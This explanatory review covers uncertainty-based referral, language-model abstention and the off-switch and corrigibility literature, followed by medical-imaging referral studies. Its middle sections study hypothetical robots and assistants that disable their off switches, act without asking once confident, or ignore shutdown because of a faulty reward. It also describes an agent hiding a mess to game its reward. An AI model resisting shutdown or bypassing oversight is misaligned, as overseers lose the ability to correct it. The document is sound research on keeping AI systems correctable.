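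By these figures, a person who checked only the hedged answers would review about 17% of all answers and find about a quarter of the errors. The error rate would be 40% on the remaining answers, compared with 44% on all answers. In the invented hospital, referring 20% of the scans found 60% of the errors. Sadi and colleagues instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, so hedging might be a better referral signal under other instructions.

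### Do language models abstain or ask?

In a hospital, a separate rule usually decides when to refer a case by comparing a score with a threshold. A chatbot or an agent that writes software often has to recognize for itself when to stop and ask. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that standard tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average. In Chow's terms, the test penalizes a referral as much as a mistake, so a model never scores higher by referring. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 75% sure.

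Kalai and colleagues want the most prominent benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few more tests for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds that some errors are unavoidable after a model's initial training, particularly on facts that appear only once in the training data. OpenAI, where several of them worked, concluded in *Why language models hallucinate* that false statements are still not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

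So far, models often answer when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it. In a comparison of one model's successive training stages, the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, as Kalai's argument would predict.

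The models in *AbstentionBench* mostly date from 2024, but newer ones have shown the same pattern. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared small and medium-sized open reasoning models with 83 people on underspecified questions. All the models were worse than the people at recognising when to abstain, and they tended to be worse than versions of themselves without reasoning training. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning text to identify the missing information, but then carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't report this in their answers. These models therefore have some signal of their own ignorance, unlike the networks Gal described in 2016.

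Agents have more opportunities to ask, because they may find out only halfway through a task that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or confused three to five pieces of necessary information in each. The agent could ask a simulated person for them. These are the results for the database tasks:

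| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Missing items it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, the best of the four models solved 9.4% when it had to ask. Such figures are low partly because an agent needs every missing item to solve a task. An agent that independently found each of four items 80% of the time would find all four only 41% of the time. The simulated person was also unhelpful, replying "irrelevant question" unless the agent asked about one of the removed items. But the need to find every item doesn't affect the share of missing items that the agents asked about, which was below 30% for the two GPT models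 on both kinds of task. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

Robots may be worse at handing decisions to a person. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading vision-language models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction that a robot should not simply carry out. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the image, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to several objects. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason for longer made it abstain less.

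### Making models ask, and finding someone to answer

Training can improve how models ask questions and when they abstain. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a medium-sized model for asking relevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between databases and programming. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping once they had established that information was missing, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average without making the models much worse at answerable questions. Instructions may also help. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites work by Bonagiri and colleagues in which telling agents to quit when uncertain made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful.

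Each question takes up someone's time, so asking more is not always better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an agent simulate how much an answer would improve its action, and ask only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. This is close to Chow's rule, except that the agent resumes the task after the person answers. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an agent that always asked. It also asked about a fifth as many questions as an agent trained to ask for clarification, which satisfied 44% of preferences.

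Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral, but a busy person can't answer every question immediately. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagined a car alerting its driver, who was "hopefully not sleeping at that time". *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who supervises many agents and is only occasionally available. An agent can submit a question, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the information elsewhere. This suits office work much better than driving, because delays in office work are usually harmless.

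Agents may also have to keep asking people questions for as long as they run. A KWIK learner can eventually stop asking, but *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents risk catastrophe unless the number of questions they ask grows in proportion to how long they run. An organisation that runs ten times as many agents for the same period would then need roughly ten times as many answers from people.

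## Could uncertainty make an agent seek and accept human correction?

Referral mostly deals with uncertainty about the world, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. An agent can also be uncertain about what people want. Suppose a cleaning robot finds an object on an office floor. A better camera would help if the robot can't tell whether the object is a sweet wrapper or a phone. But if the object is clearly a handwritten note, the robot may still not know whether to throw it away, because that depends on what the person who dropped it wants.

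In 2016 and 2017, researchers hoped that both kinds of uncertainty would help people stay in control of machines. A learner that could tell where it was unsure would ask for feedback there, and an agent that was unsure what people wanted would have a reason to show *deference*, which means letting a person correct it, overrule it or switch it off.

### Rewards that cost too much to give

The reward that a reinforcement learning agent's designers really care about may take a lot of time or effort to evaluate, a problem Amodei and colleagues called *scalable oversight*. For the cleaning robot, the ideal reward might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can then earn its reward by hiding the mess under a rug.

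"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested showing an agent its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions while still judging it on all of them. The version of most interest let the agent request the reward on the occasions that would teach it most. The agent could then learn which easily observed signals predict the true reward, and when. If hiding a mess made the user look happy but led to a low reward at the next proper inspection, the user's happy look would stop being a useful signal, and the agent would be expected to avoid hiding messes. As a toy test, the paper proposed an agent that learns an Atari video game by asking how many points it scored at a few chosen moments, such as when an enemy ship blew up.

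In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a learner asks whenever its hypotheses disagree. The hope that uncertainty would make an agent seek human correction was similar, but there was no guarantee that the agent would ask about the right things.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

Two of the 2016 authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, soon tried this with four colleagues. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without showing them any reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

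1. The agent acted in a game or a simulated robot's body, and trained to get the highest predicted reward.
2. A program picked pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and a person said which clip was better.
3. Neural networks called reward predictors learned to predict the person's choices.

A predictor adds up the predicted reward over each of two clips and applies a softmax to the totals. If the totals are 2 and 1, the first clip has a 73% chance of being the person's choice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this to 71%.

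With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, they learned substantially on most of seven Atari games, though some scored well below agents that saw the real score. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The backflip is the stronger evidence that people could teach goals they could recognise but not easily program, because its reward would have been hard to write by hand.

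To choose its questions, the program used three predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. It considered ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show anyone and kept the pairs on which the predictors' answers varied most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) defines this disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of predictors that prefer the first clip. When three predictors simply vote, p(1 − p) is either 0, if they agree, or 2/9, if they don't, which is a very coarse way to rank thousands of pairs. The paper also considers information gain, which is how much the person's answer would be expected to reveal about the reward.

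Christiano and colleagues tested the rule of choosing by disagreement by replacing it with random selection. The rule made performance worse in some tasks, and they called it a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose each question by the expected value of its answer. One plausible reason, which they did not test, is that predictors may disagree most about odd clips that the agent would soon stop producing anyway. The labels in this test came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score, so the result is weak evidence of how the rule works with people, who make mistakes.

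Continuing to ask questions throughout training mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The predictors had learned only from early clips, which did not cover what the agent did later. The agent caused this distributional shift itself, by changing its behavior as it learned.

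Later evidence for choosing by disagreement is also mixed. In an ablation in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), it helped with some simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method for training language models on the prompts where several AI judges disagree most. But the judges' average score then determines which response was better, so the disagreement does not bring in a person.

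Even in the 2017 system, a separate program chose the clips, not the agent. The agent trained on the average of the three predictors, so it behaved the same way whether they agreed or not. Uncertainty can make an agent accept correction only if it affects the agent's own decisions.

### The off-switch game

A robot with the job of fetching coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched it off. It therefore has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it any instinct for self-preservation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot would leave the switch alone. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for her) but is uncertain what that utility is. It has three options:

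- act at once, which bypasses the person, for example by disabling the switch
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

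If she errs at rate e, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The same calculation for a more confident robot gives a much stricter limit:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Value of deferring to a judge who errs 10% of the time | Deferring is better if she errs less often than |
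|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

With equal stakes, the robot should defer only if it expects the person to be wrong less often than the robot. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game in much the same form, with a person who is rational with some probability. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which implies an error rate of at least 5%. A robot that made the same assumption would stop deferring once it was more than 95% sure it was right.

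The robot therefore defers less as it grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and a stopped one 0. The robot thinks its action has a 0.99 probability of turning out well, but only 60% of such actions do, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2, and deferring would have been worth 5.

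Even a confident robot can have reason to defer to a human when the stakes are high. If a bad outcome means losing 500 units of utility instead of 10, a robot that is 99% sure should still defer to anyone who errs less than about a third of the time. But the robot also has to estimate the stakes, and it can get those wrong too.

If the person always judges correctly, deferring to them is never worse for the robot than acting on its own, however confident it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general and compared it to the result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation. Here the information is the person's decision, from which the robot learns whether the action is good. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly as it would if it were certain that the reward equaled its expected value.

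The benefit still shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, a perfect judge adds 4 points for the least confident robot but only 0.1 for the most confident one, so a loss of 0.2 points from delay would make the most confident robot act alone.

### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that no person is a perfect judge. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

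They modelled a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

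σ² × (how strongly her approval responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The incentive therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of her judgement. If she presses the switch at random, her approval doesn't depend on U, and only the negative part remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly warns that a robot that is too certain, and knows the person to be irrational, has less incentive to let her switch it off.

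Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty about what people want strengthens its incentive to defer to them but makes it less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident agent would be difficult to correct and an underconfident one would be ineffective. The robot's uncertainty therefore has to match the evidence, just as a calibrated classifier's confidence has to match its accuracy.

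Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argued that perfect obedience isn't desirable. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They studied a robot that learns what a person wants from her orders and may disobey them. They proved that the best possible robot will obey every order only if she is perfectly rational. If she isn't, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it obeys only the orders that are right for her.

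A robot's disobedience is good for the person it serves if its model of her is right. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some of the things the person cared about out of the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose a cleaning robot's model includes tidiness and speed but not the value of papers on a desk. It may treat "leave the desk alone" as a mistake, because no combination of tidiness and speed would justify the order. Adding irrelevant things to the model made the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommended models that include too much over models that include too little.

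They also proposed a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks how often its model would have led it to follow a single order from someone it knew nothing about. A robot of the type they recommended should almost always do so if its model is well specified. If this one wouldn't, it keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the original robot, which had no trial, when its model left something out, and equally well when it didn't.

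### A fault in the machine itself

Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, raised a more basic objection. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that an off switch exists for the case where everything else has gone wrong, whereas the off-switch game relies on the robot's beliefs about people being sound. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game, in which a person and a robot both pursue the person's reward but only she knows what it is.)

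In Carey's simplest game, the robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which and advises the robot. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the robot's reward function, so that it values the bad gamble at 54 instead of −50. The faulty robot is as uncertain as the working one, but it expects at least 2 from the gamble whatever the person says, so it always gambles. As a result, one game in twenty ends in a loss of 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. No game can earn more than 2, so the person would be better off without the robot.

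Adding an off switch doesn't help, because switching off is worth 0 and the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from acting, so it ignores the command. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can tell it to take the safe option and switch it off if it gambles. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, the losses return.

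Carey then tried two repairs. The first, a large reward for being switched off, makes the robot switch itself off even when it is working properly. The second compensates the robot for exactly what it would lose by being switched off. This works if avoiding the switch has a downside for the robot, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit, such as spare parts it can use elsewhere.

He argued that the theorems about uncertain agents were "no substitute for a working shutdown button". To rely on them, designers would need an agent that was uncertain about everything that might matter and had no serious errors in its code. This is the realizability problem again, since the faulty robot considers two possible values for the gamble and the true value may be neither.

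Milli's trial period doesn't catch every such error either. A robot whose software can't distinguish shutting down from another action would appear to predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the trial, and then do the wrong one of the two forever. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, along with an agent that had no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. He thought such a system could feasibly be described within CIRL, but he did not describe one.

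A year later, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recorded a debate about whether this behaviour was a feature, as Milli and colleagues saw it, or a bug, as Carey did. The two sides partly agreed, since Milli and colleagues also wanted robots to err on the side of obedience until their models were better. Carey's examples show that uncertainty isn't sufficient to make a robot accept correction, but it can still be necessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in its model, a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

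### Private information and misheard answers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption and found that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

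| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The person is better off, but she can no longer refuse when the code is old.

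Giving the person more information doesn't reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can defer less when the person has more information or when the assistant has less. If either can tell the other everything they know, the one who is told can safely make the whole decision. But this may offer little reassurance about a very capable system, which could know far more than it could explain.

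Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, criticised the comparison with free information. The theorem behind it assumes that agents maximise expected utility and are certain to revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because the evidence could mislead it. The exact calculations are also intractable, so a real agent could at best approximate them.

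Neth's other objection is that an agent may misunderstand the answer. For example, an assistant is considering booking a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If there is a 2% chance that the assistant mishears "yes" as "no" or the reverse, asking is worth only about 39.7, so it books without asking.

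Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related weakness themselves, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the point. If the robot could find out what the person wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn the answer, and then decide for itself.

### Deference without uncertainty

Several recent proposals try to get deference without relying on an agent's uncertainty about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that simply maximises a single reward can meet all five usual requirements for accepting correction across the situations it considers. It therefore splits the reward into ranked parts, with rules about shutdown and tampering ahead of the task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also avoids relying on uncertainty about preferences in its model of cooperation between a person and an agent.

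According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Elliott Thornley proved that, under a few assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent the press, and one that prefers the outcome in which somebody does will cause it. He proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, which has no preference between a longer and a shorter existence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with incomplete preferences, and requires the agent's preferences about what it does to be independent of its preferences about whether it stays on.

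All of this describes idealised agents that calculate the value of their options. Neth cautions that nothing in the transformer networks behind today's large language models obviously corresponds to such a calculation. *The Veto Variable* describes a mechanism that would not need one, which it attributes to Christiano, in which training could reward a system for deferring and penalise it for avoiding shutdown. Whether the system deferred would then depend on what its training had instilled, even if it were certain about what people want.

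## What did medical imaging show about referring uncertain cases?

The results on deference concern idealised agents. Referral is easier to test because it only requires past cases with known answers, and hospitals have many of them. Medicine was also the favourite example of researchers who wanted models to report their uncertainty. Clinics use different cameras and treat different patients, so a model will often be given scans unlike its training data, and a missed disease can blind or kill a patient. Junior doctors who are unsure about a case already ask a more experienced colleague. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested whether a diagnostic network could do the same, using more than 50,000 photos of patients' eyes.

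### A referral curve for retina photos

The photos show the retina at the back of the eye, and the task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness among working-age people in developed countries. Doctors can prevent sight loss if they find the disease in time, but health services lack the capacity to check everyone at risk by hand.

Leibig and colleagues used data from a Kaggle competition, with 35,126 photos for training and 53,576 for testing. Clinicians had graded each photo from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and about 73% had grade 0. The networks classified each photo as diseased or not. One version of the task counted mild disease or worse as diseased, and the other counted only moderate disease or worse. The group also tested the networks on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photos.

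They started from a network that had done well in the competition, added dropout after each convolutional layer (the layers that search an image for local patterns), and trained it further. They diagnosed each photo with 100 runs of Monte Carlo dropout, which took less than 200 milliseconds, and used the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty. The network gave one photo a 0.36 probability of disease with an uncertainty of 0.14, and correctly classified it as healthy. It gave another a probability of 0.68 with an uncertainty of 0.27, and wrongly classified it as diseased.

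Leibig and colleagues then sorted the test photos by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones as referrals, and measured the network's performance on the rest. This is the risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of errors. On the mild-disease task, the network was right on about 87% of all photos, and on about 90% of those left after referring 20%. Out of 1,000 photos, it would misread about 130, and about 50 of those would be among the 200 referred. A doctor would therefore review about 150 photos that the network had read correctly, and would not see about 80 that it had misread.

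The main measure was the AUC (or AUROC), here the chance that a diseased photo gets a higher score than a healthy one.

| Test photos | Counted as diseased | AUC, no referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Mild or worse | 88.9% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 92.7% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Messidor | Mild or worse | 93.6% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
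| Messidor | Severe or worse | 95.5% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 97.8% |

Referring uncertain cases brought a steady but modest improvement. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) required screening to catch at least 85% of patients with sight-threatening disease and to clear at least 80% of those without it. On the Messidor photos, the networks met this standard without referring anyone. On the Kaggle photos, they had to refer between 0 and 30% of cases to meet either this standard or a second British one, depending on the task, the network and the standard.

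Random referral did not improve accuracy. The group also tested the ordinary softmax score, which they got by switching dropout off. Referring photos with scores near 50% helped less than Monte Carlo dropout did, and on the mild-disease task it was worse than random referral until the network had referred about 30% of the photos. Geifman and El-Yaniv had found the opposite on ImageNet, perhaps because their network had dropout in only one layer. Leibig and colleagues likewise found the softmax score useful for the original competition network, which had dropout only near its output.

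Leibig and colleagues also found that the photos with the highest uncertainty mostly had grades next to the border between "healthy" and "diseased". The Kaggle data contain both eyes of each patient, so they also checked patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, whom a doctor would want to see again. With a cut-off at 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred photos came from these patients, compared with about 8% of the rest, although the network had only seen one eye at a time.

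Uncertainty was less reliable for unfamiliar images. The group gave the networks 49,101 photos from ImageNet, none of which shows a retina. The networks were more uncertain about these on average, but the ranges for the two kinds of image overlapped because the networks were also unsure about many real retinas. Some photos of everyday objects therefore got a more confident diagnosis than some patients did. A second network separated them much better. The group trained it to compress and reconstruct the features that the first network extracted from retina photos, and it reconstructed the features of ImageNet photos badly. The reconstruction error measures how unusual an image is, regardless of how confident the diagnosis is. Uncertainty about the diagnosis had worked for difficult retina photos, but the safety argument relied heavily on it working for unfamiliar inputs too.

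### The same test on patients in India

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), working with Gal at Oxford, turned the retina test into a public benchmark so that other researchers could compare methods on a realistic task. They trained nine networks for each method on the Kaggle photos, with moderate disease as the threshold. They tested the networks on more Kaggle photos and on APTOS, a collection from India with different equipment and a different population.

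Mean-field variational inference, one of the methods, is a Bayesian neural network in which each weight has an independent bell-curve distribution. The "single network" in the table uses its ordinary output as a measure of confidence.

| Method | Kaggle accuracy, no referral | Kaggle, half referred | India accuracy, no referral | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
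| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3% | 88.1% | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Single network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Random referral | 84.2% | 84.8% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Without referral, the methods are about equally accurate, so the differences after referral come from the uncertainty estimates. Combining several dropout networks worked best on both the Kaggle and the Indian photos. Referral still helped on the Indian photos, but Monte Carlo dropout had to refer half of them to match its accuracy on the Kaggle photos without referral.

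Filos and colleagues also criticized the usual way of comparing Bayesian methods, which was to test networks with one layer of 50 units on the UCI datasets. These are small regression problems with 4 to 16 input variables and sometimes only a few hundred examples. Gal and Ghahramani made their 2015 comparisons this way. An earlier ranking on these datasets had put mean-field variational inference well above Monte Carlo dropout, which came second to last. On the retina photos, the order was reversed. Filos and colleagues concluded that some methods had "overfitted" their uncertainty to the small datasets, and that researchers had been putting their effort into the wrong methods.

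The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the paper suggests. In its own table of results on nine UCI datasets, dropout has a better log-likelihood than mean-field variational inference on seven. The old ranking may have depended as much on how carefully researchers had tuned each method as on the datasets. Still, results on a problem with 16 inputs are a poor guide to performance on photos with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

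*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), a larger successor, appeared in 2021. It used a network with about ten times as many parameters, tried more methods and tuned them over 400 configurations. It tested two kinds of shift. In one, networks trained on photos with at most moderate disease had to diagnose severe cases. Referral worked well here. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy on the severe cases after referring about half of them, while an ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same.

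The other shift was again from the Kaggle photos, which came from the United States, to the Indian ones. These are the AUCs:

| Method | US, no referral | US, 50% referred | US, 70% referred | India, no referral | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.4% | 91.1% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% |
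| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% |

On the US photos, every method performs better on the photos it keeps as it refers more of the uncertain ones. On the Indian photos, three of the four methods get worse as they refer more, and the single network is close to guessing on the 30% of photos where its uncertainty was lowest. The exception is mean-field variational inference, which was the least accurate of the four on the US photos.

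For Monte Carlo dropout on the Indian photos, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.2% as the AUC fell sharply. This can happen if, say, 85 of every 100 retained photos are of healthy patients and the network confidently calls all 100 healthy. It would be right 85% of the time without distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones, and the 15 sick patients would not be referred to a doctor.

A hospital that checked only the usual measure could easily have missed this fault. Before any referral, the networks did better on the Indian photos than on the American ones, and almost all of them met the NHS standard there. Band and colleagues found the fault because they had correct diagnoses for the Indian photos and looked at what happened when uncertain cases were referred.

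On the same Indian image collection, referring uncertain cases improved the performance of every uncertainty method in the 2019 benchmark but worsened that of most methods in the benchmark two years later. The later benchmark used a different network, image processing and tuning, so it is hard to say which change mattered. Mean-field variational inference was one of the methods that missed severe disease with high confidence, so it is not a safe choice either.

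### Predicting when doctors will disagree

All of these tests use the clinicians' grade as the correct answer, but clinicians often disagree. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, cite a study in which radiologists looking for tuberculosis disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. In the paper's own large set of retina photos, more than 20% had grades on both sides of the threshold for referral to a specialist. The paper proposes predicting this disagreement directly and using the prediction to decide which patients need a second opinion.

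If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of doctors who choose each grade, then the chance that two randomly chosen grades differ is

disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The disagreement score is 0 when all the doctors give the same grade and 0.5 when they split evenly between two grades. Raghu and colleagues trained a network to predict this score directly from the photo. The more obvious method is to train a classifier to predict the share of doctors who would choose each grade, then compute the score from those shares. They proved that this method is biased when doctors know things that the network does not.

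Suppose two groups of patients have retinas that look alike in photos, but their medical histories differ. Doctors who know the histories give everyone in one group grade 2 and everyone in the other grade 3. They never disagree, so the correct disagreement score is 0. A classifier given only the photo can at best assign 50% to each grade, which the formula turns into a score of 0.5. A network trained on the disagreement scores learns to predict 0, because every score in its training data is 0.

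In practice the gain was small but consistent. The direct method had an AUC of 78.1% at identifying photos on which doctors would disagree, compared with 76.6% for the best classifier. In a smaller set, most photos had more than ten grades, and three doctors had also agreed on a diagnosis after discussion. On this set, every direct model beat every classifier at predicting when the typical individual grade would differ from the agreed one, with best scores of 81.0% for the direct models and 79.0% for the classifiers. The direct method's ranking of photos by difficulty was about as good as one based on the grades of five doctors, and the classifier's was about as good as one based on four.

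The network's prediction here is close to aleatoric uncertainty, because experts who disagree about a photo will keep disagreeing however many others they grade. It doesn't measure gaps in what the network has learned. The network was trained to predict disagreement on familiar photos, and it could still predict perfect agreement about a photo from a faulty camera. But the prediction can help a hospital decide whom to refer a case to. If doctors disagree about a photo, sending it to one of them may not help much, and the hospital would do better to ask several.

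Doctors could also use uncertainty to check a network's segmentations, the outlines it draws around an organ or a lesion. Leibig and colleagues expected segmentation to benefit greatly from uncertainty, but they didn't test this. With Monte Carlo dropout, the network would outline the same tumour many times. A doctor might accept the measured area if the outlines nearly coincide, but if their areas range from 4 to 9 square centimetres, she should draw the outline herself, looking closely at the places where the network's outlines differ.

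*Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports that averaging over dropout runs improved three standard networks by 1.4% to 2.2%. The best network improved by 6.1% on basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, but showed no significant gain on melanoma, which is much deadlier.

### Safer care was still a claim

By 2019 the case for quantifying uncertainty in medicine had reached a wider audience. In *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making*, Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov (2019) argued that medicine had been slow to adopt AI mainly because people were reluctant to let machines make decisions that affected patients' safety. They argued that medical AI needed a "principled and formal" discipline of uncertainty quantification. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where Begoli worked, said this could revolutionise healthcare.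 In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) still found that medical machine learning often neglected the uncertainty of individual predictions.

Studies in this period showed only that networks were usually more accurate on the cases where their predictions were least uncertain. The tests used existing photos with known diagnoses. No doctor read the referred photos as part of the tests, and no patient's treatment changed.

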